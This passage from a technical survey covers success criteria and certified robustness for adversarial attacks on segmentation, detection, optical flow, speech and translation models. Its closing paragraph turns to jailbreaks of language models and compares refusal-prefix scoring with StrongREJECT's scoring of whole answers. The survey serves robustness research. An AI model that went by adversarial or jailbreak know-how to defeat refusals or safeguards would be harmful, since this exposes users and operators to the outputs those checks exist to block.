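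A criterion based on a share of pixels doesn't require every certificate to be correct. An evaluator could allow up to b false certificates and subtract b from the certified count. In simulations with a million components, Fischer, Baader and Vechev found that allowing even one error let the test certify far more components.

### How to count an abstention

These are SegCertify's results on 100 Cityscapes images, with an HRNetV2 network at full resolution and τ = 0.75:

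| Model | Certified ℓ2 radius | Correct | Abstained | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | none | 97% | 0% | 81% |
| Network trained on noisy images | none | 91% | 0% | 57% |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 11% | 59% |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.33 | 0.22 | 78% | 20% | 43% |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% | 40% | 6% |

More noise gives a larger radius but a worse segmentation. Halving the noisy image's width and height before segmentation averages out some of the noise. At a radius of 0.34, this raised the certified share of correct pixels from 34% to 86%.

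An abstention should count as a wrong pixel, because the certificate guarantees nothing there. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* adopts this rule for its comparisons. Masking out abstentions would inflate the score, and a model could reach 100% by abstaining on all but a few easy pixels. For example, if 60% of pixels are certified and correct, 5% are certified and wrong, and the model abstains on 35%, the guaranteed accuracy is 60%, but masking out the abstentions would raise it to 60/65, or 92%.

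Certified IoU can be too high even when abstained pixels are left without a class. Suppose a car covers 1,000 pixels, and the model certifies 800 of them and abstains on the other 200, as well as on 300 pixels of the road beside it. The certified IoU is 800/1,000, or 80%. But an attacker might get all 300 road pixels labeled "car" and the 200 car pixels labeled something else, which would lower the IoU to 800/1,300, or 62%. A certified mIoU calculated this way is therefore not a lower limit on mIoU under attack. The smoothed model in the table can have a higher mIoU than the network it came from because abstaining on false positives removes them from the denominator.

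A low abstention rate means little unless accuracy is reported with it. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) applied ordinary smoothing to a face segmentation model. As the noise level σ rose from 0.5 to 1, abstentions fell from 40% to 9%, but mIoU also fell, from 5.4% to 2.1%. Abstentions fell because the noise made the model's output nearly constant, which made it easy to certify.

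Abstentions also cluster at the boundaries between classes. Most of a distant pedestrian's pixels lie near a boundary, so a model may abstain on most of the pedestrian even when it certifies nearly the whole street.

### Falling back to a coarser class

Abstaining on a pixel often discards useful information. If a pixel's votes split 55% to 43% between "car" and "truck", neither label passes τ = 0.75, yet 98% of the votes are for some kind of vehicle. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) arranges the classes in a tree, in which "bus" belongs to "vehicle" and "vehicle" to "dynamic obstacle". Its method uses a first set of noisy copies to measure the gap between the two most probable classes at each pixel. The smaller the gap, the coarser the level at which it then tests the pixel. The test uses fresh copies because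 reusing the first set would invalidate it.

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, list the abstentions of both methods on Cityscapes. The set-up differs from the one in the previous table:

| σ | τ | ℓ2 radius | SegCertify | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 7% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 26% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 12% | 9% |
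| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 39% | 28% |

In this table, requiring a clearer majority (third row) gave a larger radius with fewer abstentions than adding more noise (second row).

A coarser label also guarantees less. If the model certifies only "vehicle", an attacker who turns a car into a truck has not broken the guarantee. That is harmless if the system brakes for both, but the even coarser label "dynamic obstacle" does not distinguish a person from a bus. Ordinary accuracy would give a coarse label as much credit as a precise one, so Anani and colleagues use Certified Information Gain, which gives less credit to coarser labels. It equals certified accuracy when the tree has no coarser levels.

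### One perturbation for all the pixels

SegCertify certifies each pixel separately and counts those that pass. This count is a valid lower bound on how many pixels any single attack must leave unchanged, but it can be too low because it excludes every pixel that some perturbation could change, even if no single perturbation could change them all.

Suppose a model takes one number as input and outputs two labels, A and B. An attacker may change the input by any δ between −1 and 1. Label A flips when δ ≥ 0.5, and label B flips when δ ≤ −0.5.

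| δ | Label A | Label B | Labels that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | survives | flips | 1 |
| between −0.5 and 0.5 | survives | survives | 2 |
| 0.5 to 1 | flips | survives | 1 |

Separate certificates fail for both labels, since the attacker can flip either one, so the certified count is zero. But no number is both at least 0.5 and at most −0.5, so one label always survives. An attack at ν = 100% is impossible, and counting separate certificates would never reveal it. In symbols,

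Σᵢ min over δ of [label i survives] ≤ min over δ of Σᵢ [label i survives].

In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, because the attacker may choose a different δ for each label on the left but must use the same δ for all labels on the right. A collective certificate is a lower bound on the right side.

*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023; first appeared in 2021) introduced the first such certificate. It relies on locality, meaning that each label depends on only part of the input, so an attacker must divide a limited budget among the parts. An optimisation program finds the most damaging way to distribute the changes, and no attack within the budget can change more labels than this worst case does. The paper tests the idea on graphs, such as networks of scientific papers linked by citations, where the model labels every node.

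On the Citeseer graph, which has 2,110 nodes, the average certifiable radius rose from 7 deleted attributes to 352. This average weights each number of deletions by the share of nodes the method can still certify at that number, so it doesn't mean that every label survives 352 deletions. The gain is specific to sparse graphs, where one deletion affects only nodes up to two links away. Without this locality, the method gives the same count as separate certificates, and many modern segmentation networks lack it because they use information from the whole image.

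Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, require only that a label depend more on some parts of the image than on others. Suppose an image has two regions, and the attacker's changes to them must satisfy δ₁² + δ₂² ≤ 1. Two certificates guarantee that

- label A survives while δ₁² + 0.1 · δ₂² < 0.64;
- label B survives while 0.1 · δ₁² + δ₂² < 0.64.

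Using the whole budget on one region may flip one label. To flip both, the attacker has to break both conditions. Adding the two conditions gives 1.1 · (δ₁² + δ₂²) ≥ 1.28, which requires a budget of at least 1.16. That is more than the attacker has, so at least one label is safe.

To obtain certificates of this kind, localized smoothing divides the image into a grid and smooths each cell's labels separately, with little noise near the cell and more noise far away. A linear program then finds the attacker's best use of the perturbation budget. The same paper shows that the uneven noise matters because, if every certificate is a radius in the same norm, any perturbation of the full permitted size exceeds all the smaller radii at once. Certifying the pixels collectively then guarantees the same number of them as certifying each one separately.

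Neither method would certify the example with one input number, because both labels depend on that number and the certificates record how much it changes but not whether it goes up or down.

Schuchardt and colleagues report that localized smoothing gives higher accuracy and stronger guarantees than earlier segmentation certificates. According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, however, the method needed 153,600 noisy copies and 1,204 seconds of computing time per Cityscapes image.

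### Distance between whole outputs

As Schuchardt and colleagues describe it, center smoothing (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) bounds how far the whole output can move under attack, using a distance measure the evaluator chooses. It doesn't certify individual labels. If the distance is the number of labels that differ, the bound is a collective guarantee. For the model with labels A and B, a perfect bound would be 1.

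Such a bound limits the APSR. If at most 300,000 of 2,097,152 labels can change, no attack can alter more than 14.3% of the smoothed model's clean prediction. When the APSR is measured against ground truth, the model's existing errors are added, so if 3.6% of pixels were already wrong, the limit is 17.9%. However, the bound does not identify which pixels can change, and the 300,000 changed labels could include every pedestrian in the scene.

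### Limits built into the network

The Lipschitz-based certificates of December 2025 avoid noisy copies altogether. A network is L-Lipschitz if a change of size ε in the image can't change its list of scores by more than L · ε:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* describes a version of DeepLabV3 whose layers keep L small by construction. If the two highest scores at a correctly labelled pixel differ by M, flipping that pixel takes a perturbation of at least

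Rᵢ = M / (√2 · L).

The limit on score changes applies to all pixels together, so an attacker can flip a set of pixels only if their squared radii satisfy Σ Rᵢ² ≤ ε². The certificate sorts the pixels from smallest radius to largest and counts how many can be included before the sum exceeds ε². For example, take four pixels with radii 0.06, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.2, and let ε be 0.1. Separate certificates would guarantee only the last pixel, whose radius exceeds ε. But the squared radii of the first two already sum to 0.0036 + 0.0064 = 0.01, which equals ε², so at least two of the four pixels must keep their labels.

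The result is still pessimistic, because it allows any change of scores within the budget, whether or not an image exists that produces it. It is also very fast. These are the guaranteed shares of correct pixels on Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with SegCertify running on an unconstrained network of the same type:

| ℓ2 radius | Lipschitz network | SegCertify, best σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 81.8% | 83.1% |
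| 0.17 | 77.3% | 84.8% |
| Time per image | about 0.1 s | about 60 s |

SegCertify seems to do better at the larger radius, probably because it used 120 noisy copies there but only 80 at the smaller one. A guarantee at 0.17 also holds at 0.10, so the fair comparison at 0.10 is 81.8% against 84.8%. The Lipschitz figures cover the whole test set, while the SegCertify figures cover only 100 images.

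The certificates become much weaker when the criterion concerns one class. For "person", the guaranteed IoU on Cityscapes falls from 47.4% without an attack to 31.8% at a radius of 0.01 and 3.8% at 0.1. At 0.1, the certificate still guarantees 81.8% of all pixels. An attack aimed only at mislabeling people, or at producing false people elsewhere, could ruin the class's IoU without much effect on overall accuracy.

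The researchers also certified a model that marks polyps in endoscopy images, using the share of polyp pixels that it misses. They asked how much an attacker could make it miss, and how large a perturbation a given miss rate would require:

| Radius | Largest possible miss rate (average) | Miss rate | Smallest radius that could cause it (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 70% | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 77% | 85% | 0.56 |
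| 0.3 | 87% | 95% | 0.68 |

The average miss rate can reach 77% at a radius of 0.2, yet a miss rate of 70% takes an average radius of 0.42. These results are compatible because worst damage and smallest perturbation are inverses for a single image, but their averages over many images need not be. Some polyps probably have almost no protection, while others need a much larger perturbation, which raises the average radius.

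### Guarantees that leave out the worst case

The "robustness value" that Hashemi and colleagues published in September 2025 looks like a certified share of pixels:

RV = 100 × (number of robust pixels) / (number of pixels).

The method compares predictions under perturbation with the clean prediction instead of ground truth. More importantly, it defines "robust" differently. It draws thousands of random perturbations of the permitted size, records how far the model's scores move, and uses these records to calculate a range for every score. A pixel is robust if its predicted class stays ahead of the others throughout those ranges, and unknown if the ranges overlap.

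| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Random perturbations covered | Confidence | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | UNet | 14.8 million | 99.9% | 99.7% | 5.6 min |
| OCTA-500 (eye scans) | UNet | 5.5 million | 99.9% | 99.7% | 9.8 min |
| CamVid (street scenes) | BiSeNet | 12.5 million | 99.9% | 99.7% | 18.3 min |
| Cityscapes | HRNetV2 | 65.9 million | 99% | 99.7% | 3.5 min |

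The first row means that, with 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of random perturbations leave all the "robust" pixels unchanged. In a check on one CamVid image, about three in a million random perturbations moved a score outside its calculated range. That range was about twice as wide as the one the researchers observed, so the method is cautious for random perturbations.

But an attacker doesn't draw perturbations at random. Adversarial perturbations are rare patterns, as the shuffling test by Xie and colleagues showed, and they can all lie in the remaining 0.1%, so a robustness value can't rule out an attack at any threshold. At ℓ2 radii from 0.17 to 0.82 on Cityscapes, Hashemi and colleagues could not certify 0.06% to 0.08% of pixels, while SegCertify abstained on 7% to 39%. Much of that gap probably reflects their weaker guarantee, though it applies to the original network instead of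 a smoothed one.

Niazi and colleagues (November 2026) narrow the set of perturbations in another way. For each face photograph, they find the 500 most similar ones and add noise only along the directions in which those vary, such as the shape of the mouth or the colour of the skin. At σ = 0.5, this certified 84.3% of pixels as correct, compared with 26.9% for ordinary noise. The guarantee holds for every perturbation in its region, but the region contains only combinations of at most 500 directions, so most adversarial perturbations lie outside it, however small they are. The researchers also acknowledge that the same σ doesn't mean the same amount of noise in both methods.

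### Certified radii beside attack sizes

Most of the attacks in earlier sections limit the ℓ∞ norm, while the radii for SegCertify and the Lipschitz networks are measured in the ℓ2 norm. On a full-size Cityscapes image with n = 6,291,456 colour values, an ℓ2 radius R covers every perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm up to R/√n.

| Certified ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ norm it fully covers |
|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.017/255 |
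| 0.34 | 0.034/255 |
| 0.82 | 0.084/255 |

ALMA prox needed a median perturbation of 0.24/255 to make an ordinary Cityscapes model misclassify 99% of pixels. That is about 14 times the perturbation size covered by the radius of 0.17 and nearly three times that covered by the largest radius. A perturbation of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 norm of 39, far larger than any of these certified radii. The attack and certificate results use different models and norms, so these ratios don't show that an attack just outside a smoothed model's radius would succeed.

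The ℓ2 ball also contains perturbations that a small ℓ∞ limit excludes. For example, within a radius of 0.17, an attacker could change a single colour value by 43 steps. In an 8-bit file, where every change is at least one whole step, the attacker can change at most 1,848 of the 6.3 million values within the same radius.

Comparisons in the same norm are rarer. Fischer, Baader and Vechev attacked an ordinary HRNet with an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.16 and showed a Cityscapes image that it then segmented badly. Their smoothed model has a certified radius of 0.1686, so this attack can't replace any of its certified labels with another. They picked the image by hand, but it shows that a radius of 0.17, which looks tiny in ℓ∞ terms, can rule out a damaging attack.

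*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* compares attacks and certificates on the same model. The researchers ran three attacks on 500 pet photographs and kept the worst result for each photograph. Accuracy under attack stayed above the guaranteed accuracy, as it must, and the gap widened as the perturbation grew. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two, and a stronger attack or a tighter certificate could narrow the gap.

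## Success criteria for boxes, motion, speech and text

A segmentation model outputs a fixed number of labels, and each one either matches its reference or doesn't. But an object detector can return any number of boxes, a motion estimate can be wrong by a little or a lot, and an attack can make a transcript longer or shorter. For outputs like these, the evaluator has to first decide what to count, then how much of it must be wrong for the attack to succeed.

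### Boxes around objects

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence. *Adversarial Examples*, a survey by Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), distinguishes two attacks on classifiers. A false negative attack gets a harmful input, such as malware, classified as harmless, and a false positive attack gets a harmless input classified as harmful. An attack on a detector can do both in one image, for example by hiding a real pedestrian and adding a false one. It can also relabel a car as a truck, which counts as a missed car and a false truck.

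The usual score for object detection is mean average precision, or mAP. For each class, the evaluator sorts the predicted boxes from most to least confident and goes down the list. On Pascal VOC, a box is correct if its IoU with an annotated object of that class is at least 50% and no earlier box has matched that object. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of objects found so far. Average precision is the mean precision over all levels of recall, and mAP is its mean over classes.

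Xie and colleagues used DAG to lower the mAP of one Faster R-CNN detector from 69.14% to 5.92% on 4,952 Pascal VOC images. As in segmentation, shuffled perturbations had almost no effect, lowering mAP only to 68.68%.

A detector's mAP can stay high even when an attack adds many false boxes. Suppose a test set contains ten pedestrians, and the detector finds all of them with a confidence of 0.9. An attack then adds 100 false pedestrians with a confidence of 0.6. The average precision stays at 100% because every real pedestrian ranks above every false one. A car that brakes for every box above 0.5 would still brake for all 100 false pedestrians. An evaluator who cares about such errors has to count missed, false and relabelled boxes separately, at the confidence threshold the system uses.

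Faster R-CNN first generates proposals, which are regions that may contain an object, and then classifies each one. DAG attacks these proposals rather than attacking the final boxes directly. It treats each proposal like a pixel in segmentation, as a target whose label must become wrong. But the proposals depend on the image, so after the attack the detector may generate new ones and classify them correctly. Segmentation models don't have this problem because they always label the same grid of pixels.

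Attacking every possible box would take too long, since the number of boxes grows with the square of the number of pixels. Xie and colleagues instead made the proposals denser. A detector normally discards a proposal that overlaps too much with a better one, so they raised the permitted overlap from an IoU of 0.70 to 0.90. This increased the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000. DAG then attacks each proposal that overlaps a real object at least slightly and for which the detector's confidence in that object's class is above 0.1. Any new proposal is likely to lie within a few pixels of one that DAG has already attacked, so the detector usually misclassifies it too. The mAP after the attack was lower when the proposals were denser.

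DAG can be judged by whether the selected proposals are wrong or by whether the final boxes are wrong. It stops when every selected proposal is wrong, which it achieved on more than 99% of images. The detector's mAP was still 5.92%, so some final boxes were correct, probably because the detector generates new proposals on the perturbed image.

Xie and colleagues conclude that detectors are generally harder to attack than segmentation networks because there are many more possible boxes than pixels, but their figures are mixed. For the two VGG-based networks, DAG needed 41 iterations on average for detection and 54 for segmentation, and the detection perturbation was about half the size. For the smaller networks, detection took 47 iterations and segmentation took 32. The comparison also depends on what each attack had to achieve, and the detection attack could ignore every proposal away from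 a real object.

### Motion between two frames

An optical flow model outputs an arrow for every pixel, showing how far and in which direction that point has moved between two video frames. Almost every arrow is slightly wrong even without an attack, so a count of wrong pixels needs a tolerance. The standard measure avoids the count and averages the distance between the tips of the arrows, known as the end-point error. For two flow fields a and b with N pixels,

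AEE(a, b) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − bᵢ‖₂.

If a point moves three pixels right and four down, and the model predicts no motion, the error at that pixel is 5.

Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, use this distance in two ways:

- attack strength = AEE(attacked flow, target flow), where a smaller value means a stronger attack;
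- robustness = AEE(attacked flow, flow without attack), where a smaller value means a more robust model.

They leave out the true motion because comparing with it would mix robustness with ordinary accuracy and because, they argue, the correct flow for the altered frames is unknown. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) disagrees on the second point. Its attack maximises the error against the true flow, or against the model's prediction on the clean frames where the true flow is unavailable. It assumes that an imperceptible change to the frames can't alter how anything in the scene moved. This seems right for small perturbations, but comparing with the true flow still mixes robustness with accuracy.

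The choice of target strongly affects the result. Schmalfuss and colleagues attacked RAFT, a widely used flow model, on street scenes from the KITTI dataset, with a typical change of 0.5% of the colour range, or about 1.3/255. One target was no motion anywhere, and the other was the model's own prediction with every arrow reversed. One version of their attack failed to move the perturbation from its starting values, so the 32.37 pixels between its result and the zero-motion target is roughly the starting distance. An arrow is twice as far from its reverse as from zero, so the starting distance for the other target is about 64.7 pixels.

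| Target | Distance before attack | Distance after attack | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No motion | about 32.4 | 3.54 | 89% |
| Reversed motion | about 64.7 | 18.84 | 71% |

Measured by closeness to the target, the attack towards zero motion is far more successful, but the attack towards reversed motion does more damage. The reversed-motion attack brought the prediction from 64.7 pixels away from its target to 18.84, so it must have changed the prediction by at least 46 pixels on average, while the zero-motion attack can have changed it by at most 36. Schmalfuss and colleagues consider the specific target of minor importance for measuring robustness and use zero motion to rank models. That choice limits the damage they can measure, because even a perfect attack towards zero motion changes the prediction only by the amount of motion in the scene. A fragile model would therefore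 look robust on a video in which little moves.

An attack can also optimise a loss that doesn't match the success criterion. Earlier flow attacks used cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the flow vectors. When Schmalfuss and colleagues used it with the reversed target, the attacked flow ended 86 or 129 pixels from the target, depending on how they kept the colours valid. Both distances were greater than before the attack. The vectors had probably turned towards the target direction but become much too long.

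In their ranking, RAFT and the similar GMA are among the most accurate models and the least robust, while SpyNet, an older design, is the most robust and the least accurate. *FlowBench* (Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues, 2025) tested 57 trained models under nine attacks and also found that the models with the best benchmark scores are unreliable.

An average also doesn't show how the errors are spread across the image. The average error is 5 pixels if every arrow is off by 5, but also if 90% of the arrows are perfect and the rest, which might cover the one moving car, are off by 50. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore plot how many pixels end within each distance of the target. On KITTI, CosPGD brings more pixels close to zero motion than PGD does, and its largest remaining errors are smaller.

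They also report F1-all, the share of pixels whose error is too large, which is similar to APSR. Their formula counts a pixel if its error exceeds either 3 pixels or 5% of the true motion, while the KITTI benchmark requires the error to exceed both. For a point that moves 100 pixels, an error of 4 pixels counts as a failure under their formula but not under KITTI's.

### Masks without class labels

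Segment Anything (SAM), the predecessor of SAM3, outlines the object that a user clicks on. Its output is a mask, a set of pixels with no class attached, so an attack has to change the outline and can't succeed by turning "cow" into "train".

Agnihotri and colleagues computed perturbations of 8/255 on DeepLabV3 and gave the attacked images to SAM. In their three examples, CosPGD made SAM miss a cow, miss a road and split a cyclist's thigh in two, while SegPGD caused no such failures. They judged the results by eye and argue that a numerical evaluation would be invalid, because SAM's masks have no class labels and are often finer than the annotators' masks. Three examples are too few to show how common such failures are.

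The objection applies to comparisons with human annotations. An evaluator can instead give the model the same click before and after the attack and compute the IoU of the two masks. The attack succeeds if this overlap falls below a chosen limit, such as 50%. This method requires no class labels or human masks. The 2026 study of SAM3 also uses an overlap measure, mIoU.

A new mask can have low overlap with the original and still be correct. A click on someone's shirt could mean the shirt or the whole person. If the person covers 10,000 pixels and the shirt 3,000 of them, switching from one to the other gives an IoU of 30%, which would count as a successful attack although both masks are reasonable. The result also depends on where the user clicks. An attack might erase a cow's mask when the user clicks on its head but leave it intact for a click on its back, so a success rate should cover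 several prompts for each object.

### Transcripts: wrong words or chosen words

Speech recognition turns a recording into text. The usual measure is the word error rate,

WER = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words in the correct transcript.

Word error rate is a poor measure of how much an error changes the meaning. Transcribing "test sentence" as "test sentense", an example from Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), gives a word error rate of 50%, though any reader would understand it. Dropping "not" from "do not open the door" reverses the instruction but gives a rate of only 20%.

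Like a count of wrong pixels, the word error rate gives an attacker no useful gradient, so attackers commonly maximise the developer's training loss instead. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, proposed a substitute tied to the task's own score. Let y be the correct transcript, ŷ a wrong one, and g the score that the model gives to a transcript. Houdini is

H = P( g(y) − g(ŷ) < γ ) · ℓ(ŷ, y),

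where γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution and ℓ is the task's score for the wrong answer, here its word error rate. The first factor changes smoothly with the gap between the two transcripts. Suppose ŷ has a word error rate of 50%:

| Gap between the scores | First factor | Houdini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript ahead by 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Wrong transcript ahead by 2 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

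As the model scores the wrong transcript further above the correct one, H approaches 0.5, the actual word error rate, without exceeding it. The same construction works with mIoU or any other metric that compares two outputs.

Cisse and colleagues tested Houdini on 2,620 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read speech, using "Forty Two" as the wrong transcript every time. At the smallest perturbation, Houdini caused a word error rate 2.3 times as high as an attack on the training loss. In a listening test, about 100 people could tell 53.73% of the attacked recordings from the originals, where guessing would give 50%.

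The word error rate may have contributed little to this result. The gradient of H is the gradient of g(ŷ) − g(y) multiplied by a positive number that includes ℓ. The ℓ∞ version of the attack keeps only the sign of the gradient, so this number has no effect. With a fixed ŷ, the attack raises the score of "Forty Two" and lowers that of the correct transcript. The advantage over the training loss would then come from comparing two transcripts, whatever their word error rate.

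The task's score matters more when it determines the choice of ŷ. Cisse and colleagues used the score this way for human pose estimation, in which a model locates a person's joints. Under the standard measure, a predicted joint is correct if it lies within half a head's length of the true position. For each joint, the attack uses the model's highest-scoring position outside that distance as ŷ. It reduced the share of correct joints to zero in about 100 iterations, while an attack on the training loss failed to do so in 300.

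Even when 0% of joints were correct, the predicted poses still looked plausible overall. Some errors confused left and right limbs. Such a mistake makes joints wrong by the formal measure but could leave the visible posture almost unchanged, so it would matter little to a system that only checks whether someone has fallen over.

Carlini and Wagner set a much stricter criterion for speech. The attacker chooses a sentence in advance, and the attack succeeds only if the transcript matches it character for character. They chose ten wrong sentences for each of 100 recordings and reached all 1,000 targets on DeepSpeech, a speech recognition network. They measured the perturbation's size by comparing its loudest point with the recording's loudest point. The mean was −31 decibels, meaning the perturbation's peak was about one thirty-fifth as high as the recording's. Each extra character in the target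 increased the perturbation by about 0.1 decibels.

A year earlier, Cisse and colleagues could rarely make their model produce a chosen sentence that sounded very different from the original. They concluded that targeted attacks seemed much harder in speech than in vision. The later result suggests that much of the difficulty came from the earlier attack, although the two groups tested different models.

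An exact match also depends on how the system turns its scores into text. DeepSpeech outputs character probabilities for each fiftieth of a second of audio. A greedy decoder takes the most likely character each time, while a beam search keeps several candidate texts and compares them. Carlini and Wagner used a better loss to reduce the mean perturbation to −38 decibels, but only for the greedy decoder. With beam search, the transcript was often closer to the target than to the original sentence, but not identical to the target. Such an attack fails under their criterion, even if a voice assistant would carry out the slightly misspelt command. A report of success therefore has to name the decoder, and the word error rate against the target would show how close the failed attacks came.

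Loudness alone doesn't show whether people can hear a perturbation, because even a quiet one can be audible. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, write that people could easily hear the perturbations in earlier targeted attacks. Their attack masks the changes with louder sounds. It kept a 100% success rate on full sentences, and they confirmed with human listeners that the changes were effectively imperceptible.

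### Translations and the meaning of the input

A small perturbation of an image or recording usually leaves the correct answer unchanged, but replacing one word can change a sentence's meaning. If the translation then changes too, the model has worked correctly. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) therefore requires an attack to preserve the meaning of the input and destroy the meaning of the output.

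Let x be the original sentence, x′ the altered one, y a human reference translation, and M(x) the model's translation. A function s gives the similarity of two sentences on a scale from 0 to 1. The damage to the translation is

d = [ s(y, M(x)) − s(y, M(x′)) ] / s(y, M(x)),

or zero if the altered sentence leads to an equally good or better translation. Dividing by the original score makes languages that are easy and hard to translate more comparable. The overall success is

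S = s(x, x′) + d,

and the attack succeeds if S > 1. This is the same as d > 1 − s(x, x′), so the output must lose more than the input did.

Michel and colleagues compared three ways of changing three words in a sentence. The attacker could use any replacement, could use only words that the model represents similarly, or could only introduce typing errors, mostly by swapping letters inside a word. For s they used chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters two sentences share. These are the results for one French-to-English model:

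| Permitted change | Similarity of input | Damage to output | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| Similar words | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| Typing errors | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

Typing errors are clearly the best of the three attacks, and the only one to exceed 1, when the evaluation counts the input as well as the translations. Free replacement ranks first if only the translations count.

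The distinction also matters for defence. Adversarial training on freely altered sentences alone lowered this model's chrF score on ordinary text from 55.67 to 53.39, probably because many of the altered sentences no longer matched their reference translations. Training on sentences with typing errors left the score almost unchanged at 55.60 and reduced the damage caused by typing-error attacks from 23.6% to 15.7%.

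An attack that hardly changes the input can pass the threshold of 1 with little damage. For example, an attack with an input similarity of 0.98 and 3% damage scores 1.01 and counts as a success, although the translation is nearly as good as before. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both similarity and damage, and using the combined score S only when a single figure is necessary.

The similarity measure, chrF, is a further weakness. It agreed with human judgements better than two more common measures did, but its correlation with them was only 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English. In one example, the model translates a French sentence as "This was in July 1969" and, after two typing errors, as "This is. in 1969". The measured damage is zero even though the month has disappeared, because the reference translation begins with "This is". Matching those words adds roughly as much similarity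 as omitting "July" removes.

Judging a language model's answers by their opening words raises a similar problem. Some evaluators count an attack as successful if the model's answer to a harmful request doesn't begin with a refusal such as "I'm sorry". But an answer can begin agreeably and then refuse, change the subject or contain nothing of use. Souly and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, score the whole answer instead. A refusal gets zero, and any other answer gets a score for how specific and convincing it is. They found that earlier automatic methods overstated the success of attacks compared with human judges. If 60 of 100 answers begin without a refusal but only 15 contain the requested content, the success rate is 60% when judged by opening words and 15% when judged by whole answers.
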